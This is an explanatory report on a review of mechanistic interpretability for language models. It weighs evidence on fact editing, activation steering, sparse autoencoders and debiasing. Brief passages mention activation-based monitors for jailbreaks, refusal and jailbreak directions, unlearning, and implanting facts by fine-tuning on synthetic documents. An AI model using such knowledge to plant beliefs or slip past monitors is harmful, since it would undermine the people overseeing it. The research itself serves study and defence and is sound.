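# The case by Ziyu Yao and co-authors for the practical usefulness of mechanistic interpretability

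## The review, its argument and its use by others

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a neural network's internal computations. Researchers try to work out what the parts of a trained network do, much as a programmer might try to recover readable source code from a compiled program. Much of the recent work deals with language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT. A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). The rules for that prediction come from training, not from developers, and take the form of billions of numbers. Nobody can tell from looking at those numbers why the model gave one answer rather than another.

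*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) surveys the field for newcomers. Daking Rai was a doctoral student at George Mason University in Virginia, where Ziyu Yao, the last author, is an assistant professor. Their co-authors were Yilun Zhou of Salesforce Research, Shi Feng of George Washington University and Abulhair Saparov of Purdue University. The first version appeared in July 2024 and the latest in October 2025.

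Yao and co-authors write for readers such as new doctoral students who have to pick a problem, so they organize the field by research question instead of by technique. Someone who wants to know whether a model represents the fact that a text is in French can look up that type of question in their "beginner's roadmap" and find the steps and tools for answering it.

### Definitions and techniques

Researchers do not agree on what makes a study of a network "mechanistic". The name first distinguished the field from methods that explain a model by comparing its inputs with its outputs. That leaves unclear how the field differs from older research that also looked inside models, and some researchers complain that mechanistic studies rediscover old techniques and ignore the earlier literature. Rai and colleagues adopt a broad definition from Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, "any work that seeks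 to describe the internals of a model". Under this definition, the successes of techniques older than the field can count as evidence of its usefulness.

The review covers transformers, the network design that modern language models use. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it up through a stack of layers. Each layer adds two things to the vector:

*h* (new) = *h* (old) + *a* + *f*

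Here *a* comes from the attention heads, which move information between token positions, and *f* comes from a feed-forward network that works on each position separately. An activation is any vector that a part of the model produces while processing an input.

A feature is a property of the input that people can name and that the model's activations encode. Given the token "dog", a model may encode "animal", "pet" and "has four legs". A circuit is the subset of a model's parts and connections that carries out a particular behaviour. The standard small example is the induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences. Suppose a text contains the name Dursley, which the model splits into "D", "urs" and "ley", and later reaches "Mr D". One attention head has recorded, at the position of "urs", that the previous token was "D". A second head, at the new "D", finds that record and raises the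 score of "urs" as the next token.

Of the four techniques that recur throughout the review, the logit lens takes the least computation. A model multiplies the activation at its last layer by a fixed matrix to get a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix to an activation from an earlier layer. If "pancakes", "coffee" and "bread" get the highest scores, the activation probably encodes something about breakfast. The method only detects features that are relevant to the next token. A model translating the French word "nourriture" may well encode that the word is French, but the lens probably wouldn't show it.

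A probe can fill that gap. It is a small classifier trained on labelled examples to detect whether a feature is present in an activation. If it does well on examples it has not seen before, the activation contains information about the feature. But probes and the logit lens show only correlation, so neither establishes whether the model uses the information.

Activation patching tests cause and effect by swapping activations between runs. In Rai and colleagues' example, a researcher saves the activations from two runs of the model, one on "The capital city of France is", which yields "Paris", and one on "The capital city of Italy is", which yields "Rome". The researcher then runs the France prompt again but replaces one component's activation with the one from the Italy run. If "Paris" loses its lead, the model needed that component for its answer. Conversely, if inserting a France activation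 during the Italy prompt brings "Paris" back, the component is at least partly sufficient to produce that answer. The authors generally recommend measuring the effect on the difference between the "Paris" and "Rome" logits, because that difference does not change when a component raises both equally.

Sparse autoencoders, or SAEs, deal with a problem that arises when researchers try to label single neurons. Many neurons respond to unrelated things, for instance to French text and also to Base64, a way of encoding computer files as characters. The usual explanation is that a model packs more features into an activation than the activation has dimensions. An SAE is a separate network that rewrites an activation *h* as a longer vector *z*, most of whose entries are zero, and then rebuilds an approximation *ĥ* from *z*. Training minimizes

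‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, the second penalizes using many entries at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers then read the texts that activate each entry most strongly and label the entry. The reconstruction is never perfect, and some of the labelled features may reflect patterns in the SAE's training data that the language model does not use.

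### The argument for usefulness

Rai and colleagues make their case for usefulness in separate passages of their introduction, their pages on applications and their closing discussion. This report combines those passages into the single argument below, and the wording and order of the premises are its own.

1. People worry about language models largely because nobody understands them well.
2. Causal study of a model's internals explains its behaviour more faithfully than input attribution or the model's own stated reasoning.
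3. Someone who knows the mechanism behind a behaviour can change it or watch it.
4. In some cases this has already helped.

If all of this holds, research on mechanisms is worth doing on practical grounds, whatever its scientific interest.

Yao and co-authors write that concerns about safety, reliability, generalizability and robustness "primarily stem from our limited understanding", but they assert this more than they argue for it. The claim is too strong as it stands, since a person could misuse a model that everyone understood perfectly. Their case needs only the weaker claim that better understanding would relieve some of the concerns, which is much easier to accept.

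The argument depends more on faithfulness, which means that an explanation matches what the model in fact computed. Input attribution, the older approach, highlights the words in a prompt that mattered most to the answer. In most of the experiments that Rai and colleagues cite, such highlights did not improve the joint performance of a person and an AI system, and the pair did worse than the AI alone. They suggest that this may be because highlighted words do not show how the model got from the words to the answer. Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that a model's written reasoning can misrepresent how the model reached its answer. Rai and colleagues argue that mechanistic interpretability has the potential to be more faithful than either input attribution or written reasoning, because it "mostly relies on causal techniques".

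Patching fits that description, but the logit lens and probes do not, and the broad definition of the field includes both. Patching also has a weakness, which Yao and co-authors explain at some length. A zeroed or noisy activation can put the model in a state that did not occur in training. A drop in performance may then come from the unfamiliar state, and the component may matter less than it seems to. Swapping in an activation from a similar prompt, as in the France and Italy example, reduces this risk. Yao and co-authors also acknowledge that few researchers have tested whether mechanistic explanations help people work with AI any better than highlighted words did. This leaves a gap in the argument, because the poor results for highlighted words leave room for a better kind of explanation but do not show that mechanistic explanations are better.

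Rai and colleagues give two examples of changing a known mechanism: editing the parameters where a model stores a fact, after locating them, and steering, which alters a model's activations while it runs. Their examples of watching are monitors that check the model's activations, not just its input and output text, for signs of trouble such as a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safety training).

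Both uses go beyond what patching can establish. A patching experiment shows that a component matters for certain outputs on certain prompts. Only a further experiment can show whether altering the component produces the desired change and leaves the rest of the model's behaviour alone. A monitor needs only a correlation that holds up on new inputs, so its success would be little evidence that anyone had understood the mechanism.

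There are few examples so far of mechanistic interpretability being useful in practice. They include SHIFT, a method by Marks and colleagues for removing misleading features from a classifier, studies that search models for vulnerabilities, and studies of unlearning, or making a model forget particular information. Yao and co-authors call the applications "promising" but add that researchers have tried methods like SHIFT in only a few domains.

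### What the authors concede

Rai and colleagues also present much of the case against usefulness. In a passage on practical utility, they write that most studies demonstrate applications only on toy tasks, without rigorous comparison against other methods.

The second of these faults, the lack of baselines, is the more serious. A baseline is a simpler or established method against which researchers compare a new one. Suppose a team finds the circuit behind an error, adjusts it, and the error goes away. If ordinary retraining or a better prompt would have removed the error just as well with less effort, finding the circuit had no practical benefit. Without baselines, researchers cannot tell whether it did, even if they use a large model and a realistic task.

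Yao and co-authors also relay the criticism of "streetlight interpretability", the habit of studying behaviours because they are easy to analyse. The phrase refers to a man who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. One of the best-known circuits completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John handed a drink to", where the model should supply "Mary". Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to 26 of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019. Rai and colleagues noted in 2024 that Wang's team chose the task because it is a simple algorithmic one.

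A related problem is that most of the circuits in the review's table come from small models, either GPT-2 Small, toy models with two or four layers, or Pythia-70M, which has 70 million parameters. The largest model in the table has 8 billion parameters, and one study outside it looked at multiple-choice answers in a model with 70 billion. This would matter less if the same mechanisms reappeared in large models, but the evidence on that is mixed. Induction heads turn up in many models, and studies with SAEs have found similar features across models of different sizes and designs. But Gurnee and colleagues found that only 1 to 5 per cent of neurons matched across GPT-2 models that started training from different random values, and Zhong and colleagues found that two models can learn different circuits for the same arithmetic task.

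In their roadmap, Yao and co-authors advise readers to study a behaviour that the model already performs with high accuracy, because poor performance suggests that the mechanism is ill-defined or missing. This is sensible for a first research project, but it is also another limit, because people who hope to use circuits to repair a model usually start from something it does badly.

### How the text changed

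The 2024 version was shorter and more doubtful about safety. Rai and colleagues wrote, citing the critic Stephen Casper, that the exact role the field could play in AI safety "is unclear". The October 2025 version omits that sentence. In the same part of the text, Rai and colleagues now report that researchers have found directions in a model's activations (patterns across many neurons) that correspond to truthfulness, refusal and jailbreaking. They describe these directions as useful for monitoring and for "limited control".

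The deletion should not count as a change of verdict. Yao and co-authors still caution that, for "enumerative safety" (the plan to list all of a model's features and inspect the dangerous ones), researchers have found features related to safety but not the circuits that use them. The newer introduction still reports concerns about scale, generality and practical applications to problems such as AI safety. The new material on monitoring is a real addition, but it shows the field helping with one safety task and leaves its larger role as uncertain as before.

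The passage on practical utility changed more. In 2024 it was a short paragraph in which Yao and co-authors criticized the lack of baselines and named one exception, SHIFT, a method that had beaten several baselines. By October 2025 they had moved the criticisms about toy tasks, small models and the streetlight effect under the same heading, and had added the work on unlearning and on finding vulnerabilities. They had earlier listed usefulness as one of several open problems, but the later passage ends by calling a stronger emphasis on practical utility "crucial for reinforcing the field's credibility".

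They also added a table that distinguishes their survey from three others, partly by its coverage of applications such as knowledge editing, steering and AI safety. But that coverage is thin. The applications section takes up about one of the survey's roughly 35 pages, and most of the text explains techniques and findings.

### Use by others

The review has served mainly as an introduction to the field. Yao and Rai gave a tutorial based on it on 14 July 2025 at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the main academic meetings on machine learning. In *ICML 2025 Tutorial on Mechanistic Interpretability for Language Models*, Yao and Rai (2025) state that the tutorial follows the review's outline. According to the abstract on ICML's own page, *Tutorial on Mechanistic Interpretability for Language Models*, the tutorial aims to help newcomers pick up the field and use its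 techniques in their own applications.

Ganguli's *Applied Physics 293 Explainable AI*, a reading list for a Stanford course, also includes the review, placing it second among the review articles with a link to the tutorial beneath it. The list also has a research paper by Rai and Yao on how written reasoning helps models with arithmetic. Stanford University's *Surya Ganguli*, a staff profile, dates the course to autumn 2025. The course is about how to get from measurements of a network to a conceptual understanding of how it computes, in brains as well as in AI, according to its catalogue entry, Stanford University's *A modern explainable AI approach to Theoretical Neuroscience*. By listing the review, Ganguli recommends it as a guide, but this doesn't show whether he thinks the knowledge is useful for building or fixing models. The same list includes an article on sceptical views of interpretability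 research.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) organize their survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, which appeared in July 2026, around practical use. They divide earlier surveys into those that treat the field as an observational science and those that have begun to connect understanding with use. They place the review by Rai and his co-authors in the second group. They write that the surveys in this group do not define and categorize methods well enough for practical purposes, cover applications incompletely, and describe them too generally for a reader to act on. In a longer version from April 2026, they add that such surveys often blur the line between tools for diagnosis and tools for intervention.

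For the 2024 review and its successor, the complaint about coverage is fair, given the single page on applications, but the complaint about categories is only partly fair. Rai and colleagues separate locating components from interpreting them and give a workflow for each, but they offer no comparable workflow for changing a model.

Zhang and colleagues describe a process with three steps. A practitioner first locates the parts of a model responsible for a behaviour, using patching, probing or one of four other families of methods. The second step is steering, which they define more broadly than most as any deliberate change to those parts. This can mean scaling or replacing an activation, retraining a small set of parameters, or adding a vector, so that an activation *z* becomes *z* + α*v*, where *v* is a direction that represents something like truthfulness and α sets the strength. They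 distinguish diagnosis from intervention by purpose, because the operation can be identical. For example, a researcher might set an attention head's output to zero to see what breaks, which is diagnosis, or to suppress an unwanted behaviour, which is steering. The third step is improvement, where they sort applications into eight areas, ranging from safety and bias to more efficient training. They also tag more than 200 papers by method.

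The size of that collection shows how many researchers are trying to use knowledge of mechanisms, but it is weaker evidence that this knowledge is responsible for their results. Zhang and colleagues admit that the field has no standard way of evaluating methods for locating components, and that interventions often depend on a single such method with no guarantee that it found the right parts. Rai and his co-authors made a similar complaint about evaluation in 2024. The newer survey also bases part of its case on the claim that progress through larger models and more data is increasingly running into bottlenecks, but its introduction offers no evidence for this.

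Yao still treats the usefulness of interpretability as an open question. In July 2026 her university announced that she had won a CAREER award from the US National Science Foundation, worth $674,100 over five years, to study how language models write computer code. Her team will examine how models apply programming syntax, recall knowledge and reason about a task, and how training shapes each of these. She also plans to use AI to automate much of the experimental work, which researchers now often have to design by hand. Many traditional techniques also do not run efficiently on the leading models, which may have hundreds of billions of parameters. "The interpretability research community has not caught up," she said in George Mason University's *NSF CAREER award allows researcher to look under AI's hood*. She asked, "Can interpretability actually help us build better AI systems?" and said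 she wants the research to yield practical benefits for AI coding systems.

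## Editing stored facts and steering output

Rai and colleagues describe two ways of changing a model, editing and steering. An edit to the weights applies to every later prompt, whereas the model returns to its original behavior once someone switches steering off. Researchers have compared both with methods that need no knowledge of mechanisms, so editing and steering are a fair test of the claim that such knowledge helps people change a model.

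### Rewriting a fact

A language model that reads "The Space Needle is in the city of" normally continues with "Seattle". In Rai and colleagues' example, an editor wants the model to answer "Paris" instead. The model should also give the new answer when the prompt is reworded, and it should still place Seattle's other landmarks in Seattle.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) made such edits with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which they introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first looked for where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls a fact. They used causal tracing, a form of activation patching with three runs. In the first run, they run the model on the normal prompt and save its activations. In the second, they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", after which the model will probably get the answer wrong. In the third, they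 add the noise again but restore one saved activation. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that activation carried information needed for the answer.

The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Restoring a single activation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Feed-forward networks accounted for up to 6.6 points at that token, and attention for only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward networks in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of its name.

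A feed-forward network multiplies its input by one weight matrix, applies a simple non-linear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix, *W*. Meng and colleagues treat *W* as a store of keys and values. The key is the vector that goes into *W* and represents the subject; the value is the vector that comes out and represents what the model knows about that subject. To move the Space Needle, they need a new matrix *Ŵ* that returns a new value *u* for the Space Needle's key *k* and treats other keys almost as before. The solution is

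*Ŵ* = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (*u* − *Wk*) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k*)

*C* describes how keys vary across ordinary text, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia. Λ is proportional to the gap between the value the layer should return and the one it returns now. Multiplying *Ŵ* by *k* cancels the denominator and gives exactly *u*. The added term is called "rank-one" because it is the product of one column and one row of numbers. Of all the changes that would produce *u*, it disturbs the other stored pairs least, measured by squared error. Meng and colleagues get *k* by averaging the key over 50 random opening texts. They get *u* by searching numerically for an output that makes "Paris" likely but barely changes how the model continues "Space Needle is a".

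They tested ROME on CounterFact, their own collection of 21,919 false statements such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". The table gives the success rate on 7,500 of them.

| Method | New fact wins over old | Also wins when reworded | Similar subjects unaffected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
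| Knowledge Neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Fine-tuning, which is ordinary further training, usually changed facts about similar subjects as well as the target. Capping the size of the weight changes prevented this, but the edit often failed when the prompt was reworded. ROME did well on both counts. Knowledge Neurons also starts from interpretability, by picking out neurons that seem tied to a fact, but it mostly failed to insert the new fact, so basing a method on interpretability did not guarantee that it would work.

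Meng and colleagues meant ROME as a tool for studying how models store knowledge, not as a practical way to update models. It edits one fact at a time and only in one direction, so a model that now places the Space Needle in Paris may still name it as Seattle's iconic landmark. Fifteen volunteers judged text from ROME-edited models to be more consistent with the new fact than text from models edited by constrained fine-tuning, but somewhat less fluent.

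### Whether the location matters

ROME's success suggested that locating a fact in a model shows where to edit it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this inference on 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly. They traced each fact, then edited it at nine different layers. If the inference were sound, an edit should work best at the layers where tracing had located that fact.

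A larger tracing effect did not predict a more successful edit. At layer 6, the default for ROME in the model tested, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent.

ROME scored above 96 per cent on average at every layer tested except the last, so much of the 94.7 per cent probably reflects the failure at that one layer, and there was little else for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they scored edits on reworded prompts and on similar subjects, and when they used a different model, dataset and method of locating facts. They also tried other tasks where a fact's location ought to matter more, such as erasing or strengthening it, and tracing explained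 at most a further 3.2 per cent of the variation.

Hase and colleagues suggest that a model builds up information about a subject over many layers, so an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. If so, tracing can correctly locate a fact without helping to choose where to edit it. They do credit tracing with drawing attention to the last token of the subject's name, where ROME works better than at other tokens. This is a real contribution from mechanistic work, though a less precise one than the original argument implied. Some later users of ROME skip tracing. *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of editing moral judgements, applies ROME at the layer a software library sets by default.

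The best reply is *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024), which Rai and colleagues cite as an example of practical use. Guo and colleagues agree with Hase's team about causal tracing, since edits guided by it often did no better than updating the whole model. They argue that tracing favours the parts of the model that extract a fact and format it as an answer, because it measures effects on the final output. They recommend instead changing the earlier feed-forward layers that look the fact up, because a fact that never enters the model's activations cannot reach the output by another route.

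To find those layers, Guo and colleagues trained probes to read an athlete's sport from the activations at each layer, using 1,567 athletes who each play one of three sports. They picked the layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest, then fine-tuned only those layers to give 16 or 64 athletes a different sport. For comparison, they fine-tuned other selections, including parts chosen by tracing and parts chosen at random, and kept the number of trainable weights equal across these. They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

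The methods performed about equally well on the original prompt format. But when the researchers switched to multiple-choice questions, models edited at the lookup layers gave the new answer more often than models edited using the other selections, by a margin of more than 40 per cent. The researchers also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. As much as 63 per cent of the supposedly forgotten information came back after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20 per cent after edits to the lookup layers. Using probes, the researchers could still recover the original sport almost perfectly from the early layers of models edited with causal tracing.

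This is good evidence that understanding a mechanism can improve an edit, because the random selections control for the effect of training fewer weights. The evidence on durability comes only from the athlete task, because on CounterFact the old facts hardly came back under any method. When Guo and colleagues gave every basketball player a new sport, such as golf, most selections performed about equally. The advantage on side effects was also small, since on CounterFact the other selections altered similar facts only slightly more often.

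Later work adds two practical limits. First, ROME's edits are recognizable, and *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows how to identify the altered layer from their rank-one pattern and the kind of fact from the changed weights. Second, editors are limited in how complex a fact they can insert. *Believe It or Not* (2025) compares AlphaEdit, a newer editor of the same family, with prompting and with fine-tuning on synthetic documents that all take the new fact for granted. AlphaEdit links a subject to a new object, but the researchers wanted to implant facts with several parts, which are too complex for a one-sentence edit. Fine-tuning on synthetic documents can implant such facts, but without extra precautions, the retrained model brought up the new fact in reply to unrelated questions.

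### Steering and where the direction comes from

Most steering adds a vector *v* for some concept to an activation *h*, with strength α:

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

Researchers can get *v* in several ways. They can average the activations on texts that contain the concept and subtract the average on texts that do not. They can also use the weights of a trained probe as a direction, as Nanda and colleagues did to change the output of a model that plays the board game Othello. A third option is to use an SAE, which has a vector for each feature.

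Rai and colleagues give two main examples. In 2022, Geva and colleagues found that some feed-forward neurons promote safe, non-toxic words, and suppressed toxic language by manually switching those neurons on. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the activation in proportion to how active it is, so switching one on applies the same rule with the neuron's vector as *v*. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues found SAE features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, for concepts such as unsafe code and gender bias, and changed the model's output by manipulating those features.

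Templeton's team did this by clamping, which means holding a feature at a fixed value whatever the text. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) gives the steps: the SAE converts the activation into a list of features, the researcher replaces one entry *z* with α, the SAE converts the list back, and the researcher adds back the SAE's original reconstruction error. This simplifies to *h*′ = *h* + (α − *z*)*v*, so clamping is ordinary steering with a strength that adjusts to the text.

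Both examples show that people can find something meaningful inside a model and use it to change the output. However, Rai and colleagues give no scores for either example and don't compare them with simply asking the model to behave differently. Steering of this kind also doesn't require much knowledge of a mechanism, since Templeton's team did it without knowing the circuits involved.

### Steering against prompting

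*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) supplied the missing comparison. It tested steering methods at two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B (2 and 9 billion parameters), with 500 concepts per layer taken from the published labels of SAE features. Each method had to make the model work a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers to ordinary instructions. A second language model scored every answer 0, 1 or 2 separately for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that scores 0 on any of them gets 0 overall. For each concept and method, Wu and colleagues chose the steering strength that scored best on half the instructions and measured the score on the other half.

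They also tested whether each method could detect a concept in a text, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 (a direction trained both to detect and to steer) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference between averages | 0.239 | 0.942 |
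| SAE feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Prompting beat the other methods by a wide margin, and its lead grew with the size of the model. It scored about 0.7 on the smaller Gemma and about 1.07 on the larger one, while SAE features stayed below 0.2 on both. Stronger steering did not help, because in every method a larger α made the model worse at following the instruction.

The probe's two scores matter most for the premise that knowing a mechanism helps to change it, because the probe was among the best detectors and one of the worst ways to steer. Wu and colleagues saw the same with SAEs. When they used labelled examples to choose the feature that best detected each concept, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917 but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. A direction that reliably detects a concept can therefore be poor at producing it. ReFT-r1 did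 much better at steering because its training included steering, which supports working on activations but not the idea that researchers should understand them first.

AxBench is not entirely fair to SAEs. Its feature labels came from an automatic process that, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, tends to describe single words and miss more abstract ideas. If a label is wrong, steering with the feature will fail even if the feature itself works well. Prompting also has an advantage in models trained to follow instructions, although anyone who wants to control such a model can use that advantage too.

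### Choosing better features

Several later papers argue that SAEs did badly because researchers steered with the wrong features. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features*, score each feature by whether amplifying it promotes the words that the logit lens associates with it. Dropping the low-scoring features improved steering more than dropping the same number at random.

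Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested whether SAEs that are easier to interpret also steer better. They trained 90 SAEs on three models and had a language model describe each feature and then predict which texts would activate it. They rated an SAE as more interpretable when these predictions were more accurate. The rank correlation between interpretability and the AxBench steering score was positive but weak, at 0.298, where 1 would mean that the two rankings agreed completely. It was stronger among the sparsest SAEs, which use the fewest features at a time.

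Wang and colleagues then selected features by how much amplifying each one changed the model's confidence about the next token. On Gemma-2-2B, this raised the steering score from 0.133 to 0.328, compared with 0.233 for the selection method Arad's team used. The methods ranked in the same order on the other two models, where the highest score was 0.399. These are large relative gains, but prompting scored about 0.7 on Gemma-2-2B in AxBench, though with different concepts.

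Wang and colleagues found a correlation close to zero (−0.069) between an SAE's interpretability and its percentage gain from this selection. More interpretable SAEs therefore did not benefit more from choosing features well, but the result leaves open whether they still steered better afterwards. The abstract's claim that the link between interpretability and steering vanishes after selection is broader than this analysis supports. In this work, the most useful guide to steering was a direct test of a feature's effect on the output, which researchers can run without understanding the feature.

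Other results from 2026 also suggest that selecting features is difficult. Researchers usually pick the features with the strongest statistical link to a behaviour, but *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that this is not the best choice across several tasks and steering methods. Some features hardly respond to steering. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), the share of features that needed more steering strength than the researchers had tested ranged from 2.7 per cent at layer 20 of a 9-billion-parameter model to 46 per cent at layer 36.

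Jørgensen and Hansen make the strongest case for SAEs. They replaced the automatic labels with tags people had given their own posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and matched each tag to the feature that was active on posts with that tag. They also chose the steering strength separately for each feature. On Gemma-2-9B, features from several of the sites steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. This held even without the step that checked a feature's effect on the output, so in this case a good label did predict what a feature would do.

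This result supports the premise more than the weak correlation Wang's team found, but the two are compatible. Wang and colleagues averaged over randomly chosen features with automatic labels, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches from each site. Jørgensen and Hansen therefore showed that some features work well for steering, but not that a user could find one for any given concept. Their tags were also simpler than AxBench's labels, and prompting improved with them too.

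Prompting stayed ahead overall. Steered answers contained the concept nearly as often as prompted ones, so the remaining gap must lie mostly in fluency and in following the instruction. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering with features "controlled damage" and consider it less useful in a working product than in research, where it can confirm that a feature's label is right.

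## Finding and repairing the cause of a failure

Repair starts with an error, whereas editing and steering start with a change that someone wants to make. The case for repair depends on the claims that people can learn why a model errs by examining its internals, and that they can use this diagnosis to work out what to change. The first claim could be true and the second false, just as a doctor can correctly identify a disease that has no cure.

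### Removing features that should not matter

The review's fullest example of repair is SHIFT, which Rai and colleagues present as a new way for people and AI systems to work together. Marks, Rager and colleagues designed it for classifiers that rely on the wrong signal (*Sparse Feature Circuits*, 2024). They trained a classifier on activations from Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier could succeed just by detecting gender. The test data had equal numbers of men and women in each profession.

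SHIFT first estimates how much each SAE feature contributes to the classifier's accuracy. Let *m* be the classifier's error on a biography (the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the right label) and *z* the feature's activation. Switching the feature off changes the error by

*m*(with *z* set to 0) − *m* ≈ −*z* × ∂*m*/∂*z*

The approximation on the right avoids running the model again for every feature. Marks and colleagues made it more accurate by using the gradient at ten points between 0 and *z*. This gave them a circuit with 67 features. They read the texts that activated each feature, judged 55 features to be irrelevant to profession, and set those to zero. Some of the 55 promoted female-associated language in biographies of women. As an optional last step, they retrained the classifier on the same biased data.

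In the table, a gender score of 50 means that the classifier's answers contain no information about gender. The worst group is whichever of the four groups, such as male nurses, the classifier gets wrong most often.

| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| Removing 55 neurons | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
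| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Training on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Concept bottleneck probing, the main competitor, trains a classifier whose only inputs are how closely an activation matches each concept in a list. Marks and colleagues gave the neuron method an unfair advantage by using the balanced data to choose which neurons to remove, but SHIFT still beat it easily. They also tried to pick neurons by hand but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. This is good evidence that SAE features are a better unit than neurons for this kind of repair.

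The SHIFT result is weaker evidence that the repair needed interpretability. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and training an ordinary probe on the biased data. At layer 1 of the same model, the probe scored 93.7 per cent overall and 89.2 per cent on the worst group, which matches SHIFT with retraining. At layer 4, which Marks's team used, it scored only 86.5 per cent. The post also reports that most of SHIFT's gain came from ten features that respond to individual words.

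Deleting words works only if someone already knows that gender is the problem, whereas SHIFT is supposed to help people discover the problem. But Marks and colleagues had built the bias into the data, so their experiment hardly tested discovery. The post faults the dataset, not the method, and mentions promising results on harder datasets, though still in fairly artificial settings.

### Errors in closing parentheses

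Yao's group studied an error that nobody had planted. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, ranging from 124 million to 7 billion parameters, on unfinished lines of code such as "print(str(str(454", which needs three closing parentheses. The models have separate tokens for one, two, three and four closing parentheses, so every prompt has one right token and three similar wrong ones.

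All seven models were almost perfect when the line needed one or two parentheses. When it needed four, the four GPT-2 models scored 0 per cent and Llama2-7b 1 per cent, while Pythia-6.9b and CodeLlama-7b scored 83 and 87 per cent. Size alone doesn't explain the failures, since GPT-2 XL also scored 0 per cent with three parentheses, while the smaller GPT-2 Medium scored 93 per cent.

To find the cause, Rai and colleagues applied the logit lens to the output of each attention head and feed-forward neuron at the last token. They counted a component as correct on a prompt if it scored the right token at least as high as the three rival tokens. They called a component's mechanism "sound" if the component was correct at least 70 per cent of the time on more than one of the four sub-tasks. They called a mechanism "faulty" if it was reliable only on a narrow range of prompts and promoted wrong tokens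 elsewhere.

Sound mechanisms were rare. Of CodeLlama's 1,024 attention heads, 27 reached 70 per cent accuracy on a single sub-task, six on two, and one on all four. That one head was right almost every time, more often than the whole model, which was right 96 per cent of the time. Even the better components usually raised the scores of some wrong tokens along with the right one. Rai and colleagues concluded that the models fail because many unreliable components outweigh a few reliable ones.

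Their repair, RASteer, turns up the reliable ones. It ranks heads first by the number of sub-tasks they handle and then by how consistently and selectively they promote the right token. It multiplies the output of the top heads by a factor α between 1.1 and 2.0 before the model adds it to the token's vector:

*h* (new) = *h* (old) + α*a* (chosen heads) + *a* (other heads) + *f*

The method boosts the same heads on every prompt, since a user wouldn't know in advance how many parentheses a line needs. With ten heads boosted, GPT-2 XL's accuracy rose from 0 to about 100 per cent on the three- and four-parenthesis sub-tasks. With 60 heads boosted, every model reached about 100 per cent on every sub-task, except GPT-2 Small on four parentheses, a failure that Rai and colleagues could not explain. Boosting feed-forward neurons did little, particularly in the smaller models.

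The result supports the diagnosis fairly well. Boosting a head that always favoured four parentheses would have ruined accuracy on the easier prompts, but it stayed almost perfect. However, RASteer does not change the faulty components, so it does not directly show that they caused the errors. In Pythia, boosting either of two non-overlapping sets of four heads raised accuracy to about 100 per cent, so the ranking does not identify a unique set of heads.

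Rai and colleagues checked for side effects on HumanEval, a standard set of 164 programming problems. With 20 heads boosted, CodeLlama fell from 30.48 to 29.87 per cent and Pythia rose from 10.36 to 10.97, a difference of one problem each. Llama2 rose from 11.58 to 17.07 per cent, or nine problems. The GPT-2 models, which had some of the largest improvements from the repair, could not solve any HumanEval problems before it, so this check could not show whether boosting harmed them.

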